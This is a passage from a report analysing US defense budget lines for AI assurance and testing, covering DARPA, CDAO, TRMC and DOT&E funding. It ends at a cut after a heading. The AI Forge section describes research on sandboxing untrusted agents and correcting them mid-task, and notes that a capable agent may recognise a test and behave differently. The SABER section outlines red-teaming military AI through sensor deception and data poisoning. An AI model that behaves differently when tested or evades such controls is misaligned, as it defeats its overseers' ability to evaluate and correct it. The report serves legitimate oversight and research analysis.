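| 0603767E Sensor Technology | $259.3 million | 0603467E DARPA Advanced Technology Development | Inferred from the description |
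| 0603739E Advanced Electronics Technologies | $148.4 million | 0603469E Advanced Enabling Technologies | Subject documented, old number inferred |
| 0603760E Command, Control and Communications Systems | $591.0 million | 0603469E Advanced Enabling Technologies, in part | Subject documented, old number inferred |
| 0603286E Advanced Aerospace Systems | $241.5 million | 0603467E or 0603468E Advanced Complex Systems | Unclear |
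| 0603287E Space Programs and Technology | $175.1 million | 0603467E or 0603468E Advanced Complex Systems | Unclear |

Matching an old line to a new one doesn't establish where any single program went, because DARPA could have split an old line's programs among several new lines. The entry for 0602025E matters most for AI assurance, but it is an inference, so readers should check it against the R-2A exhibits before including it in a total.

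The renumbering also makes percentages hard to compare. Assured Autonomy's $17.5 million was 4.3 percent of its budget line in FY2019. The same amount would be 1.3 percent of 0602025E as enacted for FY2026, because the new line also funds quantum computing, microelectronics and solid rocket motors.

### The programs running now

DARPA's current assurance programs include AI Quantified (AIQ), Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), CLARA, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), and AI Forge. The table lists each program's most likely budget line and any publicly available amount.

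| Program | Most likely line | Public amount |
|---|---|---|
| AIQ | 0602025E, inferred from a phrase in a summary | None found |
| ANSR | 0602025E, inferred from a phrase in a summary | None found |
| CLARA | Unknown | None found |
| SABER | 0602025E, or 0602303E for FY2025 money | $8.6 million in two contracts awarded in FY2026 |
| AI Forge | 0601122E or 0602025E for DARPA's share | None found |

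AIQ deals with a weakness of ordinary testing. A classifier that labels 98 percent of test pictures correctly may still fail on a particular kind of picture, and the average score doesn't show which kind. The program looks for mathematics that would let developers guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do.

ANSR combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which software follows explicit rules. For example, if a drone's neural network reported a truck in the middle of a lake, a rule that trucks don't drive on water would lead the system to reject the report. The rules are also easier for an evaluator to check than a neural network alone.

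The evidence for where AIQ and ANSR sit in the budget is two of the subjects listed in HigherGov's summary of the AI project in 0602025E: "AI robustness and quantification" and "assured neuro-symbolic reasoning". The second phrase is close to ANSR's full name. The first fits AIQ but could also cover SABER, whose name includes the word "robustness". HigherGov gives no program names or amounts for the project. The summary describes the FY2026 request, which suggests that DARPA still planned to fund this work that year, but it doesn't show how far either program had progressed by late 2026.

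CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, also combines machine learning with automated reasoning. It focuses on building large systems from smaller parts whose logic people can check. Nothing in HigherGov's summaries of DARPA's FY2026 lines clearly corresponds to it. The closest phrase is "scalable AI reasoning" in the basic research project Math and Computer Sciences, but that could describe many programs.

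Searching the new lines for "assurance" still turns up mostly work other than AI assurance. The cyber projects in 0602025E and 0603469E use formal methods to show that ordinary software is free of certain faults. This is software assurance and may involve no AI. The better matches are in Math and Computer Sciences, where HigherGov lists both "AI assurance" and "trusted algorithmic decision-making". The summary doesn't break down the project's funding, so these entries could be worth several million dollars or much more.

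### SABER

DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, is dated March 12, 2025. According to the synopsis reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA BAA*, SABER focuses on deliberate manipulation, whereas much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes in a system's surroundings.

SABER aims to find out how vulnerable a deployed military system is. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the military lacks effective ways to assess this. DARPA's approach is to form a red team, a group that plays the attacker, from the organizations that win contracts. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that a team that knows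 only offensive hacking can compete without experts in physical attacks, since DARPA will combine the winners into one team.

The FAQ also says that the systems under attack include a drone with color and thermal cameras and a ground vehicle from RACER, DARPA's program for fast off-road autonomous driving. The vehicle has color cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Another bidder asked whether it was enough to fool one sensor, and DARPA answered that the red team would have to consider effects on several. This makes the test harder and more realistic. A pattern painted on a truck might fool the drone's color camera, but the engine's heat would still show in the thermal image. The attackers would have to defeat both cameras or exploit the way the drone combines their data.

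DARPA also planned to give the red team different amounts of information about each system, to measure how much an attacker's access matters. As with GARD, the results would be evidence only about the attacks that researchers tried.

Only two contract amounts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to the February 2026 report in Military & Aerospace Electronics. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award, HR001126CE029, for $4,699,075 on February 1, 2026. Together they total about $8.6 million, which is a minimum for the program because other teams may also have contracts. The total is not an annual budget, since one contract can cover several years.

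The award notice carries the product code AC12, which the government uses for applied research in defense. Among DARPA's new applied research lines, 0602025E is the obvious candidate for AI work. The code is only suggestive evidence of the budget line, though, because contracting officers choose product codes separately from the budget. The fiscal year is also uncertain, because Congress normally lets the department commit RDT&E money over two years. A contract signed in February 2026 could have used FY2025 money from the old line 0602303E.

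### AI Forge

AI Forge is the broadest of the current programs. It began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." The partners named in the plan are the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university research outside medicine, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

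In January 2026, the program held a workshop with eight companies that build the most capable AI models and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA released on June 1, 2026. DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), explains that many AI problems that matter for national security have no immediate commercial use, so private companies don't focus on them.

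DARPA's *Critical AI Challenges for National Security* lists 15 research challenges under three headings. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

The interpretability challenges aim to make the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Many existing methods can show that an input feature mattered to a decision, but DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Another challenge is about agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. DARPA wants methods that can trace an agent's failure back to the step that caused it, even without access to the model's internals. For example, if an agent planning a supply run sends a convoy out short of fuel at step 40 because it misread a fuel figure at step 3, the methods should identify step 3. DARPA also wants software that produces explanations automatically,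 with checks to catch those that sound convincing but are wrong.

DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out what people intend. The five challenges under this heading cover different stages of a system's life:

- Researchers would build models that recognize the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high.
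- They would keep a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from, including parts that other AI systems wrote.
- They would design sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy.
- They would develop ways to correct an agent while it is working, such as by taking away one of its tools.
- They would create tests whose results predict how an agent will perform in real use.

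In the sandbox challenge, checking every action before an agent takes it would be safest but could make the agent too slow to be useful. DARPA suggests, as one option, requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest without delaying them. An agent could then read a map without waiting but would need approval to send an order.

The testing challenge is the closest to AI assurance as defined here. DARPA notes that fixed tests predict real performance poorly, partly because a capable agent may learn that it is being tested and behave differently. The challenge is meant to produce evidence for a broader assurance case that also includes monitoring and containment. Assured Autonomy worked on the same kind of case for vehicles with learned components.

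The adversarial robustness challenges continue GARD's line of research. DARPA wants AI that is designed from the start to keep working as intended under deliberate attack.

Not all of AI Forge is assurance work. One interpretability challenge is about judging AI systems that do scientific research, and is partly meant to speed up discovery. DARPA also hopes the program will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. The program's budget is not public, but counting all of it as assurance would overstate the total somewhat.

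In June 2026, DARPA asked university researchers to describe their capabilities by June 22. It then planned to launch a forum of universities, companies and government representatives that summer to fund and manage short research projects led by universities. A nonprofit would run the forum, and the companies' role would include giving researchers access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power.

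### Which budget would show AI Forge

Neither DARPA's announcement nor its list of challenges gives an amount or a budget line, so the answer depends on how the partners divide the cost.

DARPA's share would come from the Defense-Wide account. University research on open scientific problems would fit the basic research line 0601122E, where Math and Computer Sciences already includes AI assurance. It could also fit the AI project in 0602025E. The FY2026 request is unlikely to list AI Forge by name, because the administration released that budget on June 30, 2025, before the AI Action Plan. The FY2027 justification book is the first where a named entry would be likely. If DARPA paid for the January workshop and other early work with money for general AI studies, those costs may never appear under the program's name.

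NSF's share would not appear in Pentagon budget documents because NSF has its own appropriation and doesn't publish R-2 exhibits. Erwin Gianchandani, who spoke for NSF in DARPA's announcement of the program, heads NSF's technology, innovation and partnerships directorate, so that directorate's budget is a sensible place to start. CAISI's costs would fall under the Commerce Department and may be mostly staff time, which is hard to separate from the center's other work.

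Company contributions are even harder to find. If a company lets a university team use its models and computers for free, that access could be worth more than the team's grant, but it would not appear in any federal budget.

If DARPA gives the nonprofit one large award and the nonprofit then pays the universities, federal award records may show the nonprofit as the recipient and list the universities separately as subrecipients. Adding the two would count the same money twice. Money could also be counted twice if one agency transferred its share to the other, because DARPA's budget might show the money while NSF's award records showed the projects. To avoid this, a total should count each dollar where Congress first provided it and use later transfers only to identify who did the work.

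### Searching by office name

DARPA also renamed two of its six technical offices in 2026, which affects searches for solicitations and contracts. On May 20, DARPA (2026) announced that the Information Innovation Office (I2O) had become the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) and the Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) had become the Multi X Office (MXO). The first change matters more for AI assurance because I2O issued the SABER solicitation.

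Renaming the offices did not move any money between budget lines. DARPA's program elements belong to the agency as a whole, not to its offices, and the FY2027 R-1 came out in April, before the announcement. The new line numbers date from the FY2026 budget, so they did not result from the new office names.

The office name matters when searching for solicitations, however, because the office has issued two general calls for research proposals in one fiscal year under two names, and a search for either name misses the other call. I2O published the first, HR001126S0001, in November 2025 under its old name, as listed in G2Xchange's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025). DARPA put that call on hold during the change, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026). It then published the second, HR001126S0011, on June 22, 2026,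 in *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026).

DARPA revived the name IPTO from an office that dates from the 1960s and worked on early AI and computer networking, so a search for "IPTO" alone can also mix that office's history with the current office's programs. Limiting the results to documents from May 2026 onward removes most of the old material.

Solicitation and contract numbers are safer search terms than office names because they stay the same if DARPA renames an office. All of the DARPA numbers above begin with HR0011, followed by two digits for the fiscal year. SABER's solicitation, for example, is HR001125S0009.

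## Testing and assurance in the Chief Digital and AI Office's budget lines

DARPA's programs end after a few years, so another organization has to make their results usable by the rest of the military. For AI testing, that has mainly been CDAO, which received some of GARD's tools. CDAO funds its testing work through large budget lines that also pay for data, computing and software. Money moved sharply between those lines after FY2025, and the line that paid for test frameworks that year had 96 percent less money in FY2026.

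### From the Joint AI Center to the research and engineering office

CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI across the military. JAIC's early research money was in 0604532K, a budget line of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. The agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gave JAIC the task of establishing "key AI building blocks and standards", an early form of the testing role that CDAO later took on. Tracing this work back before CDAO therefore requires searching for a line number ending in K instead of D8Z.

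By 2021 JAIC was working with three other bodies in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to a timeline published by CDAO: the Defense Digital Service, which builds software and responds to crises; the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a platform for analyzing the department's data. The department combined the four into CDAO in 2022. The new office's head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official.

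On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls this "an effective demotion". The reasons in Feinberg's memo included faster delivery, closer links between AI research and operational use, and clearer responsibility for funding the department's main AI platforms.

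The Congressional Research Service (2025) also quotes both sides of the argument that followed. One critic said that moving an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary tells the force "This isn't a priority." Supporters described the move as the next step in a uniform, AI-first push. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, said that having the department's innovation offices under one official had let CDAO "move much more quickly."

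His reply is about delivering AI, which an office can do faster with more, less or the same amount of testing. The move's clearer effect on testing is that CDAO now has the same boss as the department's developmental testing office, which oversees tests of systems still in development. That could make it easier to share tools. It also means one under secretary is responsible both for getting AI to troops quickly and for much of the testing that might delay it.

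The move did not change any budget numbers, because CDAO and the research and engineering office both belong to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. CDAO's current head, Cameron Stanley, submitted *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House hearing on science and technology (S&T) in May 2026, but the office's work still does not count as S&T in the budget. All of CDAO's lines in the R-1 are in activities 4, 5, 6 and 8, so a total of the department's S&T funding leaves out everything the office does on testing.

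### What the testing work consists of

CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a guide on the office's website, describes testing as continuing throughout a system's life. It asks teams whether they chose performance measures that suit the task and setting, whether they tested the components as well as the whole system, whether they can monitor the system in use, and whether they have clear indicators for retiring it.

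For the drone with the vehicle classifier, a component test would measure the classifier alone on a set of stored pictures. An integration test would run it on the drone, where vibration blurs the images and the onboard computer may have to skip frames. Monitoring would compare the pictures from each mission with those used in testing. An error rate above 5 percent for a month might be an indicator for retirement. The guide is a set of questions for teams to ask themselves, so it is useful for planning tests but is not evidence that any system passed one.

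USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains why such testing is hard. Machine learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their inputs. Engineers who load a bridge to its limit can assume it will also hold lighter loads, but a classifier that labels a truck correctly at 200 and 300 meters can still get it wrong at 250.

The best public list of CDAO's efforts is for FY2025. Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, organized an article for the trade site ExecutiveGov around the efforts in that year's budget. Several of them fit the definition of AI assurance:

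- best practices for AI testing and for assurance cases, the structured safety arguments that Assured Autonomy also worked on
- the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing AI models
- studies of gaps in the department's test infrastructure
- Continuous Operational Behavior Risk and Resilience Assurance (COBRRA), listed with the work on operating and managing models
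- tools and best practices for Responsible AI, the department's term for developing and using AI lawfully and ethically

The ExecutiveGov article expands JATIC as "Joint Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Center", so the abbreviation is a safer search term than either version of the full name. Other efforts on the list, such as Perceptor and Smart Sensor, do not have testing or assurance in their names.

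Language models need different tests from classifiers. A picture of a truck has one correct label, but there are many good ways to summarize forty supply reports, and a summary that reads well can still omit the only report of a fuel shortage. Testers therefore need people or other software to judge the answers, and they also need to check that those judgments are accurate.

CDAO's clearest budget entry for language models is the Frontier AI initiative in the FY2026 request. According to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, it is meant to speed up the use of advanced commercial AI through prototypes and experiments with generative AI companies and military commands. It would also help the department buy such models for use at several classification levels. The part closest to assurance is a plan to develop criteria for taking on new pilot projects. Those criteria could require a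 model to pass demanding tests, or they could focus mostly on cost and usefulness to a command.

It is harder to tell which of these efforts are still running in late 2026. The table compares the FY2025 evidence with what came later.

| Work | Evidence for FY2025 | Later evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frameworks and tools | Part of the AI/ML Scaffolding project | Testing tools in the FY2026 request for Alpha-1 | Probably continuing |
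| JATIC | Named effort | Same Alpha-1 entry, without the name | Unconfirmed |
| Assurance-case practice | Named effort | None found | Unconfirmed |
| COBRRA | Named effort | None found | Unconfirmed |
| Test infrastructure gap studies | Named effort | None found | Unconfirmed |
| Responsible AI | Named effort | An objective in the FY2026 request for Alpha-1 | Probably continuing |
| Criteria for language model pilots | None found | Part of Frontier AI in the FY2026 request | Planned, start unconfirmed |

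The "probably continuing" entries rest on a request that Congress largely funded, which is weaker evidence than a recent contract or software release.

An organization chart from CDAO (2025), dated February 13, lists a deputy for "Acquisition & Assurance". The deputies on a later CDAO leadership page include ones for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise work and policy. This change of titles does not show whether testing stopped, because if the office is now organized by mission, its testing staff may work inside those groups.

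### The six budget lines

CDAO's research money appears in six program elements in the FY2027 R-1. The table gives the Department of War's amounts, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Line | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2026 reconciliation money (spend plan) | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0604123D8Z CDAO demonstration and validation | $330.3 million | $9.1 million | $5.0 million | $11.2 million |
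| 0604133D8Z Alpha-1 Development Activities | $48.5 million | $395.9 million | $250.0 million | $1,469.8 million |
| 0608140D8Z Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | None | $387.2 million | None | $481.8 million |
| 0604122D8Z JADC2 Development and Experimentation | $413.2 million | $293.6 million | $275.0 million | $2,109.9 million |
| 0604124D8Z CDAO, Military Intelligence Program | $10.3 million | None | None | None |
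| 0606135D8Z CDAO Activities | $8.9 million | None | None | None |
| Total | $811.3 million | $1,085.8 million | $530.0 million | $4,072.7 million |

The FY2025 amount for 0604122D8Z combines its two entries, under budget activities 5 and 6. JADC2 stands for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services. The JADC2 line accounts for just over half of the FY2027 request for the six lines. Some of its experiments may well test AI, but its title does not indicate research on testing methods.

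CDAO's total budget will have grown fivefold in two years if Congress grants the FY2027 request. But someone who looked up only the line with CDAO's name and "demonstration" in its title would see funding fall from $330.3 million to $14.1 million in FY2026, counting both kinds of money, and then to $11.2 million.

Alpha-1 is the most important line for AI assurance. Its FY2026 total is $645.9 million, and its FY2027 request is $1,469.8 million, of which $500 million is mandatory funding. That $500 million is part of the $350 billion that the Department of War (2026) requested for the whole military outside regular appropriations. If no law provides that money, Alpha-1 could receive at most $969.8 million under the request, still about two and a half times its regular FY2026 funding.

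### Cut or transfer

The drop in 0604123D8Z could mean that CDAO ended the work, moved it to other lines, or did some of each. The evidence points mostly to a transfer.

The old line, 0604123D8Z, and Alpha-1 already paid for related work in FY2025. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* summarizes the old line's FY2025 exhibit, which includes a project called AI/ML Scaffolding. CDAO uses "scaffolding" to mean shared infrastructure, tools and practices that help other offices develop AI. The project included frameworks for AI testing, as well as services that CDAO provided "through Alpha-1". The name Alpha-1 therefore referred both to work in the old line and to a separate line with its own $48.5 million.

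*CDAO Supporting DoD Autonomy Efforts With Autonomy Scaffolding*, an earlier article in the trade publication Defense Daily, presented the Alpha-1 portfolio as a set of scaffolding services, with autonomy as one of three lines of effort. The FY2026 request for Alpha-1 fits that description, since it included data labeling, development pipelines, testing tools and simulation. HigherGov's summary of the request describes one of its two projects, AI & Autonomy Enterprise Enablers, as reflecting "a significant realignment and expansion of activities."

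Two smaller lines show the same pattern. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists a request of zero for 0606135D8Z in FY2026 because the department was moving and consolidating its Responsible AI funding. Responsible AI appears among Alpha-1's objectives for the same year. The intelligence line, 0604124D8Z, had paid for Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. HigherGov's summary of that line, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, describes its resources shifting to an AI/ML Scaffolding project in FY2025. The line still shows $10.3 million in FY2025 actuals despite a request of zero, so the shift was incomplete.

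In regular funding, the old demonstration line and the two smaller ones lost $340.5 million between FY2025 and FY2026, while Alpha-1 gained $347.4 million. These amounts are consistent with a transfer but don't prove one. The close match is probably a coincidence, because the old demonstration line also paid for Advana and a secure development platform called SUNet, which would fit better in the new Enterprise Platforms line.

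Excluding command and control, CDAO's lines totaled $398.1 million in FY2025 and $792.2 million in regular appropriations for FY2026. Even if all the funding for the old work moved to the new lines, about $394 million of the FY2026 total came from elsewhere.

Some of that could be money for new work, but some could have come from accounts outside RDT&E. The Enterprise Platforms line is in activity 6.8, which also covers running software. If the department moved the cost of running a data platform from operation and maintenance accounts to 0608140D8Z, the research budget would grow without any additional work. The R-1 covers only research accounts, so it isn't enough to rule this out.

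In March 2024, the department still expected 0604123D8Z to receive $380.9 million in FY2026 and $378.9 million in FY2027, according to HigherGov. When it released the FY2026 budget on June 30, 2025, it requested $582.6 million for Alpha-1. The decision to move the money therefore came between those dates, at least six weeks before Feinberg's memo, so the new reporting line did not cause it.

The FY2026 request for Alpha-1 is hard to compare with what Congress provided. Regular appropriations were $186.7 million below the request, but the total including reconciliation money was $63.3 million above it. The comparison that includes reconciliation money may be fairer, because HigherGov gives a single amount for the request and the department counted on that money when it prepared the budget.

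A transfer between lines also doesn't establish that each effort continued. CDAO could have moved the scaffolding project to Alpha-1 and ended the assurance-case work. The FY2026 justification book for the Office of the Secretary of Defense could settle this. The R-2 for 0604123D8Z should explain the drop in its comparison with the previous budget, and the R-2A exhibits for Alpha-1 should name the efforts moved there.

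### Working through FY2025

FY2025 is the best year for trying to separate out the testing money, because it has the most detailed list of efforts and is the last year in which the old line was large.

Actuals for all of CDAO's lines total $811.3 million. Excluding command and control, the total is $398.1 million, of which $330.3 million is for the demonstration line. The department had requested $371.8 million for that line, $41.5 million more than the actual amount. The difference could reflect changes by Congress, the small business set-aside or transfers during the year.

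The next step is to divide the line by project. The HigherGov summary describes work on scaffolding (including testing frameworks), digital talent, data platforms and data quality. Data quality is somewhat relevant to AI assurance, because a classifier trained on mislabeled data will learn the errors. But the data quality work in the summary concerns logistics and personnel records, so it doesn't belong in an assurance total.

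Martin's article gives CDAO's FY2025 funding as $139.9 million, which is far below the request for the demonstration line alone. The figure is also a request rather than enacted funding, because Congress did not pass full-year FY2025 appropriations until March 2025, a month after the article appeared. It was most likely the request for the scaffolding project. The article's headings start with that project, and the presence of Smart Sensor would make sense if Maven's resources had moved there. If the $139.9 million was for scaffolding, the project made up 38 percent of the line's request.

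The last step is to separate the project's assurance efforts from its other work. JATIC, the test infrastructure studies, the best practices for testing and assurance cases, COBRRA and the Responsible AI tools would count as assurance, while Perceptor, Smart Sensor and DREAM, a reference design for AI systems, would not. The amount for each effort has to come from the project's R-2A.

If the $139.9 million requested for FY2025 does cover the scaffolding project, it is an upper limit on the request for testing and assurance. The true amount must be well below that, since the project also paid for Maven's work and development services, but there is no reliable minimum. Entering either $139.9 million or zero in a total of AI assurance spending would be wrong.

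CDAO's lines have one advantage over DARPA's, which is that they should come with R-3 exhibits because they are beyond the science and technology stage. These exhibits list product development separately from test and evaluation, but the headings describe a contract's role in its project. A contract to write JATIC's software could appear under product development because the software is itself a product, and a contract to test a data platform could appear under test and evaluation even if the platform has no AI in it. Someone using the test and evaluation subtotal to measure AI assurance spending could therefore miss the main AI assurance effort and count unrelated testing.

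### Testing inside a much larger Alpha-1

Testing research is harder to find after FY2025 because it is a smaller part of a broader budget line. Alpha-1's FY2026 request had two projects. Alpha-1 Development (project 081) covered AI services for the whole department, including testing tools and Responsible AI. AI & Autonomy Enterprise Enablers (project 773) covered data, simulation, Frontier AI and the AI Theater Cloud, which provides computing and secure workspaces for allies.

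Project 081 is the first place to look for JATIC's successor, but project 773 could also include some testing. For example, a team might use simulation software both to train a classifier on artificial pictures of trucks in fog, which is development, and to find out where the classifier fails, which is assurance. The exhibit would probably show one amount for both.

The $17.5 million that DARPA's Assured Autonomy program received in FY2019 equals 2.7 percent of Alpha-1's FY2026 total and 1.2 percent of its FY2027 request. CDAO could therefore be spending more on testing than DARPA did on Assured Autonomy, its best-known assurance program, without mentioning testing in any title. Spending on testing could also have stayed flat while the line grew thirtyfold from FY2025 to the FY2027 request. Alpha-1's growth is only weak evidence that the department is spending more on testing AI, though it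 is good evidence that the department wants more AI.

Alpha-1 also funds both AI services and the tools to test them. DARPA's GARD program assigned building and evaluation to separate organizations. CDAO could do the same within a single budget line, and the R-3 exhibit could show whether different contractors do each job.

Policy can change the amount of testing without changing any of these lines. The department's AI acceleration strategy dates from January 2026, so the FY2027 request, published that April, is the first budget that could reflect it. If such a policy let a program field a model after two weeks of tests instead of two months, the R-1 would look the same. Alpha-1 could also fund good test software that no program has to use. The program that owns the system, or the test ranges and offices that serve the whole department, would usually pay to run the tests.

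## The Pentagon's test organizations

CDAO develops software for testing AI, but it does not run the Pentagon's test ranges or judge whether a weapon has passed its tests. The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) develops test technology and ranges for the whole department, and DOT&E oversees operational tests, in which troops use a system under realistic conditions.

The budgets of the Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) don't measure spending on AI testing, although the offices' names suggest that they hold most of the money for it. Hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare took 60 to 74 percent of TRMC's main research line each year from FY2022 to FY2024, and DOT&E mostly reviews tests that other organizations run. The two budgets are also moving in opposite directions. TRMC's main research line had $304.6 million in FY2025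 actuals, and the FY2027 request is $3,834.1 million. DOT&E's appropriation was $348.7 million in FY2025 actuals, and the FY2027 request is $112.4 million.

### Research, equipment and oversight

Suppose the Army wants to know whether it can rely on the drone with the vehicle classifier. It can't fly every possible mission, so it needs research on test methods to learn how to find the conditions in which the classifier fails. It also needs test equipment, including a range, vehicles with known positions, and cameras and computers to record what happens. Finally, someone has to fly this particular drone and compare the results with its requirements, and an independent office may check that the test was fair.

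| Kind of work | Example for the drone | Lines to check |
|---|---|---|
| Research on test methods | Software that searches for conditions in which the classifier fails | 0603941D8Z, and part of DOT&E's 0605814OTE |
| Test equipment | An instrumented range or a flight simulator | 0604940D8Z, and part of 0603941D8Z |
| Testing or oversight of one system | Test flights, or a review of the test plan | The drone's own program element, 0605804D8Z and DOT&E's 0605118OTE |

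Each kind of spending supports a different conclusion, so a combined total for all three would not help with the questions a reader is likely to have. A new test method can help with many later systems. Equipment may have nothing to do with AI, since a tracking radar follows a drone the same way whether or not the drone carries a neural network. Only tests of the drone itself produce direct evidence about it.

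### The growth of TRMC's main line

The Department of War's *DoW Critical Technology Areas* lists TRMC among the six organizations under the department's chief technology officer, along with DARPA and CDAO. TRMC's main research budget line is 0603941D8Z, "Test & Evaluation Science & Technology".

The line was small for years. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* shows $81.2 million in FY2014 actuals and $186.0 million in FY2020. In March 2024 the department forecast $224.1 million for FY2026 and $248.1 million for FY2027. The FY2027 request is more than fifteen times the forecast for that year.

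| Fiscal year and status | Whole line | Autonomy and AI project | Share of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 actual | $463.1 million | $21.0 million | 4.5% |
| 2023 enacted | $972.4 million | $99.0 million | 10.2% |
| 2024 request | $345.4 million | $47.4 million | 13.7% |
| 2025 actual | $304.6 million | Missing | Missing |
| 2026 total, both kinds of money | $1,674.1 million | Missing | Missing |
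| 2027 request | $3,834.1 million | Missing | Missing |

The project amounts come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023). HigherGov labels the FY2024 amount "Enacted", but it is safer to treat it as a request, because it matches the requested amount to the nearest thousand dollars and comes from a budget released before Congress passed that year's defense appropriations.

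The R-1 gives only the line's totals. The reason for the growth has to come from the line's R-2, in the FY2027 justification book for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Until someone checks the R-2, the cause is unconfirmed, and the request is not evidence of a large new effort to test AI.

The line's earlier jump is a reason for caution, because most of the added money had nothing to do with AI. For FY2023 the department requested $315.1 million and Congress added $657.6 million, bringing the total to about three times the request. Electronic warfare testing received $298.5 million of the addition and testing of high-speed weapons received $188.7 million, together about three quarters of it. Autonomy and AI received $76.3 million, or 12 percent.

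Much of this "science and technology" is also equipment. The high-speed project was converting Global Hawk and Reaper drones into a flying range called SkyRange, which collects data during hypersonic missile tests. It had also finished assembling a ground facility for testing engines and sensors in hot, fast airflow. This work counts as research in the budget because it produces new test technology, but it is closer to building a range than to working out how to test a classifier. A request of several billion dollars could easily be mostly for aircraft, facilities and instruments.

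The FY2027 increase does not depend mainly on a reconciliation bill, unlike much of the growth elsewhere in the research budget. The Department of War requests only $508.9 million in mandatory money for all of budget activity 3, which contained the line in FY2025. If the line is still there, at least $3,325.2 million of its request is discretionary, and Congress will decide that amount in the regular defense appropriations bill. Part of the line's growth in FY2026 may be a one-time increase, because activity 3 received $5.4 billion of reconciliation money that year. The R-1's two FY2026 columns show the split between discretionary and reconciliation money.

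The line is now large enough to distort totals for science and technology (S&T). The department's S&T request for FY2027 is about 8 percent below the FY2026 total. Without 0603941D8Z, assuming it stayed in activity 3 for both years, the drop would be about 16 percent. A chart of total S&T spending would therefore understate the proposed cut to the department's other early-stage research.

### The autonomy and AI project

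Project 097, "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test", is the part of the line that fits the definition of AI assurance. It has its own R-2A, which lists its funding separately from that for missile testing. Part of its description still uses an older name, "Unmanned Autonomous System Test", which is a useful second search term.

The project develops methods that testers can apply to many systems:

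- To plan tests, its software looks for the boundary between success and failure. If a classifier works at 250 meters at noon but fails at 260 meters at dusk, testers can spend their flights near that boundary instead of repeating easy missions.
- To run more tests, researchers train a model to imitate a system's autonomy software. The copy runs faster than real time, and testers can run many copies at once in simulation.
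- To check machine vision, the tools look for brittleness, meaning inconsistent identification of the same kind of object. Testers can use the troublesome images for further tests or to retrain the system.
- To find safety problems, the software builds fault trees, diagrams that trace how smaller faults could combine into an accident. Engineers usually draw these by hand.
- To monitor a system that keeps learning in use, a tool warns testers when it has changed so much that its earlier validation no longer holds. The same tool can check whether a system trained in cities is still valid in a desert.

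The last of these addresses the same problem as DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, but from the tester's side. Each method has limits. A test of an imitation may not show how the original behaves in the rare situations that testers care about. Images used to retrain a classifier are no longer a fair test of it, so testers need new ones.

The department's plans for FY2023 and FY2024 added artificial training images, automatic data collection during live tests, formal methods for checking designs, and measures of how much people trust an autonomous system. The plans also included "artificial intelligence hubs" with high-performance computers for testing, so even this project mixes research with equipment that might serve many other purposes.

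The project had $99.0 million in FY2023, including $76.3 million that Congress added, so the FY2024 request of $47.4 million was a cut of about half. The request looks like a doubling in the exhibit's main table, which shows only $22.7 million for FY2023 because the money Congress added is in a separate table below. The FY2023 total is about three times the $33.2 million documented for Assured Autonomy over two years.

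A search for "artificial intelligence" also finds projects that use AI to run tests, and counting these in full would overstate spending on testing AI. Project 096, with a FY2024 request of $13.2 million, applies machine learning to the large amounts of data from tests of command systems and other weapons. One of its tools helps an Army test group check data on artillery exercises. Some of the project's work concerns command systems that contain AI, but the exhibit gives no separate amount for it. Project 098 uses AI to generate realistic network traffic for cybersecurity tests.

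### What the project might receive in FY2027

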